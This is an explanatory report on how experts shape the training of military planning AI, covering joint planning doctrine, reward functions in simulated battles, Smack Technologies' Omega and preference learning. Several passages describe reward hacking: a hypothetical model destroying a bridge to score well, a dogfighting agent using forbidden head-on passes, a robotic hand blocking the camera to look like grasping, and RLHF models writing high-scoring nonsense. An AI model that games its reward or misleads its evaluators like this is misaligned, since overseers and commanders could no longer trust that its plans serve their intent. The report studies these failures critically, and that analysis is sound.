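# Expert feedback in the training of military planning AI, and the place of human judgement in operational planning

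## How military operations are planned and where experts can teach a machine

In operational planning, a commander and staff turn an order from higher command into a plan that forces can carry out. Armed forces and their suppliers now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft such plans, and they employ experienced officers and analysts to teach the systems what a good plan looks like. People disagree about whether that teaching can replace a commander's own scrutiny of a plan, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how planning works.

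### The Joint Planning Process

Most Western armed forces divide command into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and their senior military advisers decide what a campaign is for. At the tactical level, units fight particular actions. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes the operational level, which lies between them, as the interface where strategic objectives become tactical action. While a tactical unit concentrates on one task, an operational headquarters runs several lines of effort at once, often alongside allies, civilian ministries and aid organisations. These lines of effort compete with each other. Reinforcing one may bring a local success but exhaust the force somewhere else, while waiting saves strength but gives up the initiative. Officers call the skill of handling such trade-offs operational art. Hochfellner describes it as partly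 analytical method and partly experience, creativity and judgement. A supplier that hires veterans hopes to get the second part.

The United States has a standard procedure for this work, the Joint Planning Process ("joint" means that more than one service takes part). Its manual is Joint Publication 5-0, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page calls the keystone document for joint planning. The process has seven steps. Take a force with orders to cross a river and seize a town on the far bank within ten days, because a larger army behind it needs the road through the town. (A real joint headquarters would have a bigger job than this, and an army brigade would use a close relative, the military decision-making process. The logic is the same.)

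In the first step, planning initiation, the order arrives and the commander tells the staff how long it has and what he already thinks. In the next, mission analysis, the staff states the problem, tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before proposing any plan. The order mentions only the town, but the staff works out that the force will also need bridging equipment and air defence over the crossing site. Higher headquarters has forbidden the force to destroy the road bridge. The staff assumes that the river will stay low enough to ford, and notes a risk that enemy reserves could reach the town in six hours. The commander then issues the commander's intent, which states the operation's purpose and the result it must produce. Here the result is an open road for the army that follows, so the operation fails if the force takes the town but the bridge is destroyed.

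In the third step the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans stating which forces do what, where and when. One might be to storm the bridge at dawn, and another to ford the river upstream at night and attack the town from behind. Under doctrine, each should be adequate for the mission, feasible, acceptable in losses and resources, complete, and meaningfully different from the others. The fourth step is analysis and wargaming, in which some of the staff play the enemy and the two sides go through each candidate move by move. This is when the staff finds problems, such as guns that cannot reach the far side of the town from their planned positions.

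The fifth step is comparison, usually with a table of criteria and weights. Suppose the staff scores both options from 1 to 3 on speed and on avoiding losses, with 3 the best. The bridge assault gets 3 for speed and 1 for avoiding losses, and the night ford gets 1 and 3. The bridge wins by 7 to 5 if speed counts double, and the ford wins by the same score if avoiding losses does. The weights therefore determine the result, and they come from somebody's view of what the operation is for.

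The commander then approves a course of action, changes it or sends the staff back to work. In the last step, the staff writes out the chosen course in full, with annexes for artillery, engineers, supply and other functions. The staff therefore prepares nearly all the documents, but the commander decides the intent, how much risk to accept and which course of action to follow. Joint doctrine does not bind the commander in these decisions. The Joint Chiefs describe it as official advice and call the commander's judgement "paramount in all situations."

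### Why it takes so long

The clearest example is the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process by which a US-led force plans a day of air strikes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes each stage. Between 72 and 60 hours before the flying day begins, planners turn the commander's guidance into a directive for air operations. Target specialists then need about 24 hours to develop and rank targets. Other planners overlap with them, choosing weapons for the targets and aircraft for the weapons between 48 and 18 hours before the flying day. The staff must write and send the air tasking order, which lists every mission for a 24-hour period, at least 12 hours before the flying day.

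Each choice affects the others. A radar and a reinforced bunker require different weapons, and the weapon limits the choice of aircraft. The aircraft needs a crew, probably a tanker to refuel it in the air, and perhaps an escort and electronic jamming. Often no arrangement suits every target, so the planners revise their choices and try again. Recently, they have done much of this work in Excel and PowerPoint files, and different commands hold different versions.

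Even when everything works, three or four days pass between guidance and strike. One of the two researchers saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A few aircraft stand on call for surprises, but they help little with a large change. If the commander at the river moves the crossing up by a day, several dozen planned targets must also be struck a day earlier. The on-call aircraft cannot handle that many, and it is too late to add them to the next day's order.

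Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could shorten much of this, and that the main obstacle is getting access to the data. They compare allocating aircraft to missions to the scheduling that parcel companies already automate. But in matching weapons to targets, they say, software can assemble the information but cannot replace the planner's judgement. Their case study does not cover the setting of objectives.

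### Models, rewards and decision support

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With further training, it learns to follow instructions and write documents, such as courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system of this kind that generates several courses of action for a staff.

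Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model learns to act in ways that gain more reward. For the river crossing, engineers would build a simulation and let a model attempt it many thousands of times. A reward function, the rule that turns what happens in the simulation into a score, might give 100 points for holding the town on day ten and subtract one point for every vehicle lost. But this function leaves out the bridge. A model could learn to destroy the bridge along with its defenders using artillery, ford the river upstream and score close to 100, even though it had defeated the purpose of the operation. An officer who read the function would probably notice the omission, but a programmer might not.

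Armies have made this mistake without computers. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, writes that the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and the count did not measure the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. According to a later history he cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

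Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to include leadership, morale, surprise and even luck in an equation for combat effectiveness, but South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in it. A 1988 publication of the US Congress, discussing a rival model, concluded that leadership, morale and tactical competence cannot be quantified at all. But Gallitelli also cites work on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful. A reward function therefore seems able to capture part of what an experienced officer knows but not all of it, which is one reason to ask experts to judge whole plans as well.

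A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally takes. The term describes the software's role, so it can apply to a language model, a planner trained by reinforcement learning or something much simpler. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, AI-enabled systems take in many kinds of data, generate suggestions suited to each user, let users build their own displays, share a common picture with others and connect to existing military systems. They also automate some of the steps that put a decision into effect.

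### From a plan to a weapon

A planning system proposes plans for people to consider, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, similarly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," so software that only drafts plans appears to fall outside it.

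The two are less separate in practice than on paper. Once a person approves, the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that US forces use for targeting, automatically sends target information and fire orders to the artillery units concerned. If the river plan gives a battery twelve targets on the far bank at five in the morning, the battery receives them without anyone retyping them. A plan can also direct weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose it sends armed drones to search an area north of the town between four and six, with permission to attack any armoured vehicle they detect. The drones select the vehicles, but the plan sets where and when they may attack and what kind of target they may choose. If a model drew the search area badly and a tired staff officer let it through, the error may reach the drones without anyone else checking it.

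People usually describe human control over such weapons in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, defines three terms. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input or interaction.

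The Pentagon uses its own terms, which correspond only loosely to the "loop" terms. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" with the official category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that the official term "autonomous weapon system" is broader than "out of the loop" because it includes supervised weapons. Human Rights Watch also cautioned that some weapons with a human on the loop are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited. The same problem applies to plans, since a commander with ninety seconds to review a forty-page plan is only formally in the loop.

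### Judgement in training and judgement at use

Human Rights Watch wrote its definitions for the moment when a weapon applies force. Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" to describe people who help build a model by labelling its data or correcting its answers. A supplier could therefore truthfully call a planning system human-in-the-loop because experts helped train it, even if nobody examines the plans it produces.

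This report uses separate terms for human involvement in a model's training and in its use, to avoid confusing the two. Expert-in-the-loop training is any method in which people with military experience shape what a model learns before it is used. In review at use, a person examines, corrects or approves a model's output during a real operation or its planning.

In the river example, a retired engineer officer working for a supplier might have marked down, two years before the war, every practice plan that left the bridging equipment at the back of the column. The model would then have learned to bring it forward in every plan it drafts, for every headquarters that uses it. On the day of the crossing, a staff captain might strike out the ford because she knows it rained heavily upstream the night before. She relies on facts that did not exist when the model was trained, works under time pressure,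 and answers for her correction to the commander, who is responsible for the operation. The engineer officer had more time and perhaps more experience, and his judgement affects far more plans than hers. But he could not have known what these orders would be for, and the captain cannot tell which features of the draft came from him.

Public assurances tend to cover only human review of the software's output when it is used. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That promise does not cover who taught the software which options to show those humans. If the headquarters stores the captain's correction and the supplier trains the next version of the model on it, the same correction serves as both review and training feedback.

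Expert judgement can enter a planning system at several points. Before training starts, experts can write the scenarios in which a model practises and help to set its rewards, as they do at the American company Smack Technologies. In the river example, they would decide whether the simulated enemy ever counterattacks at night and how heavily the model is penalised for a broken bridge. Experts can also compare two finished plans and say which is better, and engineers can use many such verdicts to train a reward model, which predicts the score people would give an output. They can write a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail requirements that a person or another model uses to grade a plan, such as whether it keeps the road bridge standing and names a reserve. They can correct a draft by moving the crossing site or telling the model in ordinary language to avoid the ford. The correction may change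 only that plan or may be used in further training. Experts can also label data, often long before any planning begins, by marking which shapes in thousands of aerial images are bridging vehicles and which are farm trailers. Software trained on those labels then supplies the planning model with the enemy's strength on the far bank.

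## Training in simulated wars built and scored by experts

There are no examples of a modern war between great powers for a model to learn from. "There is no training set for World War Three," Andrew Markoff told reporters in early 2026, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). Markoff served in Marine special operations and now runs Smack Technologies, whose software plans strikes. The company simulates such a war with help from people who have planned real operations, and has a model fight it repeatedly. Markoff added that the knowledge this takes is not in the doctrinal manuals.

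Smack has disclosed little about its models. The US Army Research Laboratory has published much more about a smaller effort of the same kind, so the training is easier to understand from its work.

### How a model learns from simulated battles

*First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes how the laboratory turned an Army scenario called TigerClaw into a training environment. Military experts at the Captain's Career Course, a course for Army officers at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote the scenario. In the scenario, a task force must cross a dry riverbed, destroy the defenders and seize an objective called Lion so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. The researchers rebuilt the terrain and units in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and replaced the game's score with their own.

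Each training cycle begins with the state, the information the model receives at that moment. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2024), the state is a picture of the battlefield plus 287 numbers, such as the type, position and health of each unit. The model then picks an action. To keep the choice manageable, the researchers sorted the friendly units into five groups (tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aircraft), and each group can either do nothing or attack towards one of nine sectors of the map. The game works out the outcome, including any units that either side loses, and the reward function turns that outcome into points. The learning algorithm then updates the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It makes actions more likely if they earned more points than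 it predicted, and less likely if they earned fewer. The next cycle starts from the new state.

At first the policy is close to random, so the model needs a great deal of practice. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, trained each of their models on TigerClaw for about 112,000 battles, or 70 million steps. Over all that practice, the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

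J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ is the reward after the second, and so on until the battle ends. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways the battle might go if the model follows that policy.

Both γ and E involve military judgements. Suppose that losing a unit subtracts 10 points from the score. With γ at 0.99, a unit lost 100 steps from now subtracts only 3.7 points, so the model will tend to accept late losses in exchange for early gains. With γ at 0.999, the same loss subtracts 9 points. E is an average, so it hides risk. A plan that always loses four units scores the same as one that loses none half the time and eight the other half. Commanders, who are supposed to decide how much risk to accept, might have strong views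 about that gamble.

Narayanan and colleagues chose this method because earlier planning tools, including some they had worked on, were slow and expensive to update. Whenever a new weapon or tactic appeared, somebody had to rework the tool's description of the problem by hand. They hoped for a system that would learn from simulated experience with little or no manual programming. To judge by Smack's description of its own work, much of the manual labour now goes into the simulation instead.

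### How Smack's experts build the war

Markoff founded Smack with Clint Alanis, who had served with him in Marine special operations. The company's main product, Omega, is fires-planning software, which works out what to strike, with which weapons and in what order. Dina (2026), in *Smack Technologies raises $61m*, reports that Omega uses reinforcement learning and computer vision to generate targeting options within minutes. The company showed Military Times a 14-minute demonstration video that it normally reserves for general officers (*Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count*, 2026). In the video, a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects units and boundaries, and Omega then produces plans and detailed workflows. Markoff said that Omega gives commanders several options, with the pros and cons of each, and lets users adjust what it generates.

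He gave his fullest account of the training in an interview, Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*. Simulating an entire world war is impossible, so Smack starts with the part that a particular contract requires. Staff interview people with experience of that problem, some of them employees and others called in occasionally. The company can give their answers to a simulated character to draw on, or encode them as constraints on how the simulated world may behave. Physicists add the behaviour of aircraft, sensors and weapons.

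Engineers then generate a seed scenario, a first attempt at how the fighting could unfold. Markoff compares it to a film about World War Three that the learning agents watch. Before the agents see it, the experts go through it frame by frame, marking whatever would never happen and explaining why. The engineers use these notes to generate a better version, and the review continues until the experts are satisfied. Smack can produce thousands of variations from one good seed scenario, and then it looks for the next one.

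In the river crossing from the previous section, a retired officer might tell the interviewers that enemy reserves do not move at night, and an engineer might encode that as a constraint. The variations could change the depth of the river, the weather and the number of defenders, but the reserves would always stay put until dawn. A model trained on those battles would learn that fording the river at night is safe, and no amount of practice would show it otherwise. The constraint saves a great deal of computing if the officer was right, but if he was wrong, the company has repeated his mistake in several thousand simulated battles.

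Smack's staff argue about this. Markoff said that, in theory, a perfect physical model of every platform would lead a learning system to the tactics people already use, because tactics are largely about seeing and shooting first. But the computation would take far too long. The staff therefore have to decide where human experts may be wrong and the model should explore, and where the experts are right and training should start from what they know. The choice of where to explore limits how much the model can surprise anyone.

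Some of the choices go beyond tactics, because Air Force and Navy doctrines sometimes conflict. Markoff presents his team's knowledge of both as a strength, since it lets them make what he calls a "design choice" between the two. That choice may well be a good one, but a joint headquarters would expect to settle such a difference itself, on its commander's authority, and here a company settles it in advance for every headquarters that buys the product.

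### Shaping the world and scoring the plan

In the Cerebral Valley interview, Markoff mostly describes experts correcting the simulated war. He adds that they work with the company's researchers to fine-tune both the simulation and the model, but does not explain what they do to the model. If they also help set its rewards, they influence both the simulation the model trains in and what it is rewarded for doing there.

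An expert who builds the simulation decides what happens when the model acts, such as whether reserves reach a river in two hours or six. An expert who scores the plan decides how much the result is worth, such as whether capturing a town makes up for a broken bridge. If the simulation is wrong, a plan that succeeds in it can fail against a real enemy. A plan that was scored badly may work exactly as predicted and still achieve something the commander did not want. Intelligence reports, weapons tests and the experience of recent wars can expose errors in the simulation, but scoring can only be checked against what people want the operation to achieve.

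Experts can also score a plan by judging it directly, as the next section describes. Markoff's account does not include Smack's reward function, so it doesn't show how Omega weighs a lost aircraft against a destroyed radar. In *AI Joe*, a WIRED article (Knight, 2026), Markoff says that the people who deploy the technology and see to its ethical use need to be in uniform. Many of the people who supply its military judgement have left the service, which is relevant to who answers for it, a question discussed later.

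### Knowledge that goes out of date

Markoff, who left the Marines in 2017, acknowledged another weakness to Cerebral Valley. His knowledge becomes less relevant over time, as does that of everyone else at the company. Smack therefore needs a steady supply of people who have recently served. The first people it interviews are often its own "growth" staff, the veterans who find customers and win contracts. They are probably well informed about what the armed forces currently want, but they also have a commercial interest in a product that gives those customers what they expect.

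An officer who left in 2017 never had to plan an armoured crossing under the masses of cheap attack drones that Russia and Ukraine have since used against each other. A colleague who asked him for advice would know when he served and could allow for it. People using a simulation can't make the same allowance for a constraint based on his advice unless somebody has recorded where it came from and when. The constraint keeps shaping new variations until an engineer removes it, and a staff officer who reads the resulting plan can see that the column moves in daylight but not the outdated assumption behind that choice.

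Smack's design may make outdated knowledge easier to correct once somebody has noticed it. Markoff told Vincent (2026), in *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*, that Omega consists of many small models, each for a particular purpose, so the company can retrain only the model that needs it and send out the update quickly.

The small models use a mixture of methods, from classical planning algorithms to deep reinforcement learning. A classical planner searches through rules and actions that people wrote in advance until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. It produces the same plan from the same inputs, and a user can trace why each step is there, which is not possible in the same way with a learned policy. It would therefore help a reviewing officer to know which parts of an Omega plan came from which method, but Markoff's description does not cover this. He says that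 large language models from other companies have only a narrow role.

He also told Vincent that Smack checks new data before any model learns from it, because an enemy will flood the battlefield with false signals. These checks protect the training but do not by themselves protect a trained model from false signals during an operation. Dabholkar and colleagues tested that kind of attack in StarCraft II. They assumed an attacker who knew the model's inner workings and could alter its inputs, and found that even small alterations badly damaged its performance. Smack's models are different and may be sturdier, particularly where a classical planner does the planning.

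In October 2026, US Special Operations Command agreed to pay Smack up to $7.5 million to develop a prototype of Omega. The company already had prototype contracts with the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy, and Markoff expects several services to move to production within months. He told Vincent that Omega can propose a commander's objectives for an operation, derive tactics and individual tasks from them, and link all three in one plan. In the Joint Planning Process, objectives follow from higher headquarters' order, the mission analysis and the commander's intent. A system that proposes objectives therefore does more of the commander's own work than one that matches aircraft to targets.

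No independent evaluation of Omega appears to be public. The claims about its speed and quality come from Markoff and the company's demonstration. Military Times quotes him as saying that the output looks like what a human would create, which is encouraging but expected of a system built from interviews with human planners. A more demanding test would compare Omega's plans with those of a human staff in scenarios that Smack had not written, using judges who did not know which plan was which.

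### What the TigerClaw score values

Under the Army laboratory's published reward function, the model gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and 10 for each friendly unit that crosses the riverbed. It loses 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each one that retreats back across. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which uses the same scenario, lists 16 friendly units and 17 enemy units, each representing roughly a platoon.

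Two hypothetical plans both get all 16 units across, for 160 points. In Plan A, the force attacks until it has destroyed all 17 enemy units, and loses 9 of its own. In Plan B, it stops earlier, after destroying 11 and losing 4. Under the Army's scoring, A earns 160 + 170 − 90 = 240 points and B earns 160 + 110 − 40 = 230. A model that had found both plans would choose A. The table shows what happens if the engineers change only the penalty for losing a friendly unit.

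| Penalty per friendly unit lost | Plan A: 17 destroyed, 9 lost | Plan B: 11 destroyed, 4 lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 230 |
| 12 | 222 | 222 |
| 15 | 195 | 210 |

Plan A destroys six more enemy units than plan B but loses five more friendly ones. The plans tie when the penalty for losing a friendly unit is 12, which is 1.2 times the reward for destroying an enemy unit. At any higher penalty, B wins. No engineer could look up the right penalty. A commander who must fight again tomorrow with the same troops might set it at 20, while one who has to break the defence before reinforcements arrive might set it at 8. If the penalty is fixed at 10, the model makes the same trade-off every time, although commanders would make it differently from one day to the next.

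The stated aim of the reward was to encourage the destruction of the enemy while preserving friendly forces. It does penalise losses, but it also makes it worthwhile to send a platoon across the riverbed to certain destruction if it destroys one enemy platoon first. The platoon earns 10 points for crossing and 10 for destroying the enemy platoon, then loses 10 when it is destroyed, for a net gain of 10. If it crossed and was destroyed without destroying an enemy platoon, it would end level with a platoon that never moved.

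The task force is supposed to seize Lion so that the division can pass through, but it earns no points for seizing Lion or opening the way. Crossing the riverbed and destroying the enemy are scored as proxies for both. Narayanan and colleagues knew that this was incomplete. They planned to add rewards drawn from the commander's intent, so that units would stay together as teams, attack the intended objective and behave in ways a military expert would find reasonable. The studies of 2022 and 2024 still used the same four entries.

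The game also leaves out fuel. In one experiment by Waytowich and colleagues, the trained model flew its aircraft more than three times as far as a human player had, and drove its tanks nearly four times as far. The researchers acknowledged that this could have used more fuel. In a real crossing, the tanks might have run out of fuel on the far bank.

A small change to a score, such as deleting one rule, can switch the operation a model learns from attack to defence. In their second scenario, set at the Army's National Training Center in California, Dabholkar and colleagues wanted the friendly force to defend, so they removed the points for crossing terrain and kept the points for destroying and losing units.

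Some reward weights are chosen to help the model learn rather than to reflect what somebody thinks is important. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II test in which a force can either reach a marked point or destroy an enemy group, sets a lower final reward for winning the fight than for reaching the point. A fight produces small rewards along the way, so a model needs a smaller final reward to learn it. An officer who read those numbers as priorities would wrongly conclude that the designers cared more about movement than combat. Anyone who asks experts to approve a reward function needs to tell them which numbers were set to help the model learn.

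### When the score is clear and the model still fails

A model trained with a reasonable reward function may still never learn a good policy. Waytowich and colleagues compared two ways of training on the TigerClaw score. With plain reinforcement learning, the model with more information, which received an image of the terrain, lost an average of 13.57 of its 16 units and destroyed 15.02 of the enemy's. A human player lost 2.80 and destroyed all 17. The score strongly favoured the human's way of fighting, but the model had not learned to fight that way after 112,000 battles of trial and error.

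The researchers then let the model learn from a single recorded game. The computer replayed nearly all of the human's moves, and the model took over for the last few. Once the model had finished at least 50 battles with a score similar to the human's, the researchers moved the handover a fifth of the game earlier, and they repeated this step back towards the start. Trained this way, the model lost only 2.94 units. It also destroyed fewer enemy units than the plain version, 13.17 against 15.02, although the accompanying text says it destroyed more.

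The human's recording determined which situations the model practised, and that was enough to cut its losses by more than three quarters. The human did not write the score or change the simulation's rules. Because every early lesson began from a position that person had reached, the model's practice also depended on one person's idea of the battle. Another player might have crossed elsewhere and taught the model something else.

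The human benchmark is itself shaky. In their first-year experiment, Narayanan and colleagues found that a model trained on only 8,000 battles did slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. A year later, on a version of the same scenario, plain reinforcement learning lost almost five times as many units as the human did. The two experiments differed in their set-up, and each compared the model with very little human play, so neither says much about how such a model would fare against a trained staff. (Goecks and Waytowich's language model later outscored the trained agents on average while losing more friendly units than they did, a result that depends on the same exchange rate between losses and gains.)

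The simulated units add another uncertainty. According to the first-year report, the researchers estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, aiming to keep the fight balanced. Balance is good for training, but it means that an exchange of 17 units for 9 depends partly on numbers the researchers chose to make the contest even. They wrote that greater accuracy would require wargaming experts. The people who build the simulation therefore also affect the score, because they help determine how many units there are to count.

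### Finding what the reward left out

A similar gap appeared in August 2020, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held a simulated dogfighting contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. An agent that the company Heron Systems had trained with reinforcement learning beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five times out of five. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks at short range. Air Force training rules forbid such passes because the aircraft may collide. Collisions in the simulation endangered no one, and the contest did not hold the agents to those rules.

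DARPA then put AI agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with pilots on board who could take over. The agents now had to follow the same safety rules as human pilots. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the end, the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA announced in 2024 that the pilots on board had not needed to switch the AI off during those fights. It has since started a programme on combat between several aircraft beyond visual range.

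Gaps in an AI's instructions are easier to notice in dogfighting than in operational planning. A pilot who sees an aircraft coming straight at him knows within seconds that something is missing from its instructions. A plan for two months of strikes may look sensible on every page, and planners may not notice the omission until the fuel runs out or the bridge has been destroyed.

The consultancy Booz Allen tries to catch omissions by having a planner review the AI's results, then training it again. According to the company's *AI-Powered Analytics for Indo-Pacific Wargaming*, the designers set the reward together with the client, asking for example how much preventing casualties and saving munitions matter if speed comes first. Vince Goldsmith, one of the designers, says that adjusting these weights can produce completely different approaches. The AI then plays the game overnight, perhaps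 10,000 times. In the morning the designers ask an operational planner whether the result is what he would expect. If he says that something was ignored, they add it to the reward or the simulated world and run the training again.

This involves the customer's own officers in decisions that a programmer might otherwise make alone, and it lets them judge a reward by the behaviour it produces, which is much easier than judging a formula. However, a planner will object to a surprising plan if it is foolish, and he may also object just because it is new. Each round of corrections then brings the model closer to what he already expected, although part of the reason for playing 10,000 games was to find something he had not thought of.

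The planner who sets the weights is also unlikely to be the commander who later uses the model. If the designers valued troops at 10 points each and the commander would choose 15, the model has to be retrained, unless the designers varied the weights during training and gave the model a way to respond to them. Booz Allen partly addresses this by training several agents with different rewards, so that a staff can see how a commander and a logistician would each approach the same scenario.

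## Learning from experts' comparisons and checklists

Officers can usually say which of two plans they would rather carry out, even when they cannot say how many points a plan should lose for a broken bridge. Preference learning uses such choices in place of a hand-written reward. Engineers collect many of them, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the planning model to produce plans that the reward model scores highly. The method became standard for chatbots, and most of what researchers know about it comes from chatbots and medicine. Suppliers of planning software publish very little about how they use it.

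### From choices to a score

Suppose a supplier shows 100 retired officers the two plans for the river crossing. Plan A storms the bridge at dawn, plan B fords the river at night, and 70 of the officers choose A. Engineers usually turn such choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard version:

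P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two plans, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73 percent of choices will go to the higher-scoring plan, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 percent. Working backwards from the officers' 70 percent gives

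r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

The officers' choices determine only the difference between the two plans' scores. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the reward model's prediction of which plan the officers will choose, so a high score does not mean that a plan is good. Even if both plans would lose the battle, the officers have to pick one, and the reward model is trained to score that plan higher.

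The reward model is usually a language model that engineers have altered to read a plan and produce a single score. Training adjusts it until the plans that officers preferred tend to score higher than the plans they rejected. It can then score plans that no officer has seen, which is useful because a planning model may write hundreds of thousands of drafts in training, more than any panel of veterans could read. However, most of these scores are guesses based on how officers judged similar plans.

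In the last stage, engineers train the planning model to raise the predicted score while staying near its starting behaviour:

maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a plan that the model writes, π is the model's current policy (the probability that it writes each possible plan), and π₀ is the policy it started with. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger penalty weight β penalises that difference more heavily. Engineers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for plans like the ones officers judged. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models trained without the penalty often learn to write nonsense that scores well.

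The policy that best satisfies this formula has a simple form. For any two plans,

odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship to eliminate the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, trains the planning model directly on the officers' choices, and many developers now prefer it because it is simpler to run. Both methods have the same goal, so what follows applies to both.

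### How a minority view disappears

Suppose the model was equally likely to propose either plan before training. The gap of 0.85 then has very different effects depending on β:

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A against B after training | Share of drafts proposing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 16% |
| 0.1 | about 4,780 to 1 | 0.02% |

When β is 1, the model proposes the night ford as often as the officers chose it. When β is 0.1, it proposes the ford about once in 4,800 drafts, although almost a third of the officers preferred it. Engineers normally choose β to keep training stable and the output readable. In doing so they also decide how often a commander should hear of the ford, though they are unlikely to think of it that way.

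Casper and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally makes a model's outputs less varied. This matters more for planning than for most uses of a chatbot, because doctrine requires a staff to develop courses of action that differ meaningfully from each other. A staff that asks a heavily trained model for three options may get three versions of the same bridge assault, with different timings and different artillery. A supplier can counter this by instructing the model to propose something different, or by generating options separately and discarding those that are too alike. But the supplier first has to know about the problem, and it cannot detect it from the reward model's accuracy.

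The formula also treats every 70–30 split alike. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that when each choice is anonymous and the expert must pick one side, the data cannot show why the group was divided. At least three different groups of officers could have produced the same result:

- All 100 officers waver, and each would choose A on about 70 percent of occasions.
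- Seventy officers always choose A, and the other 30 firmly object to it.
- Forty officers firmly prefer A, while 60 see nothing between the plans and toss a mental coin, so that half of them also pick A.

The learned gap is 0.85 in all three cases, but the supplier should respond differently to each. If the officers are wavering, averaging their answers removes noise. If 30 of them firmly object, they may know something about daylight assaults on bridges that the others do not, and the supplier should find out what. If most see no difference, the officers may need more information about the river.

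As a remedy, Saravanan and colleagues propose showing the same officers the same pair of plans again. Under their model, 42 percent of the wavering officers would give a different answer the second time, compared with none of the firm ones and 30 percent of the group with many undecided members. Adding a "no preference" button would then show how many were undecided. The proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first once the person's views are taken into account, but an officer who remembers his first answer may repeat it to be consistent. The supporting experiments also used only synthetic data. Even so, a supplier could easily repeat a small part of its comparisons, and it would learn something it could not learn from any number of additional anonymous choices.

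Repeating a comparison shows how firmly officers are divided over one pair of plans, but repetition alone does not sort them into schools of thought across many pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises an earlier result that this sorting requires experts to rank three or more options at a time.

### What a choice between two plans leaves out

In 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the many known problems with training AI on human feedback into those that better practice could fix and those that would remain as long as developers relied on this method. Several of the lasting problems apply directly to military plans.

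A choice between two options does not show how strongly a person prefers one to the other. Casper and colleagues imagine an option that is always worth 1 and that evaluators always value correctly. The alternative is worth 10, but evaluators recognise its value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise think it worthless. They therefore choose the option worth 1 most of the time, even though their own ratings of the alternative average 4. Comparisons may undervalue some deception plans in the same way, because an officer who sees how the deception works thinks the plan brilliant, while most of his colleagues read it quickly and think the troops are going the wrong way.

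People also judge difficult work badly. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, engineers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. An officer who compares two forty-page plans has a similarly limited view of the operation. He can check whether the annexes look right, but often can't tell whether the fuel would last. The reward model learns what officers approve of, so training favours plans that win approval, whether or not they would work.

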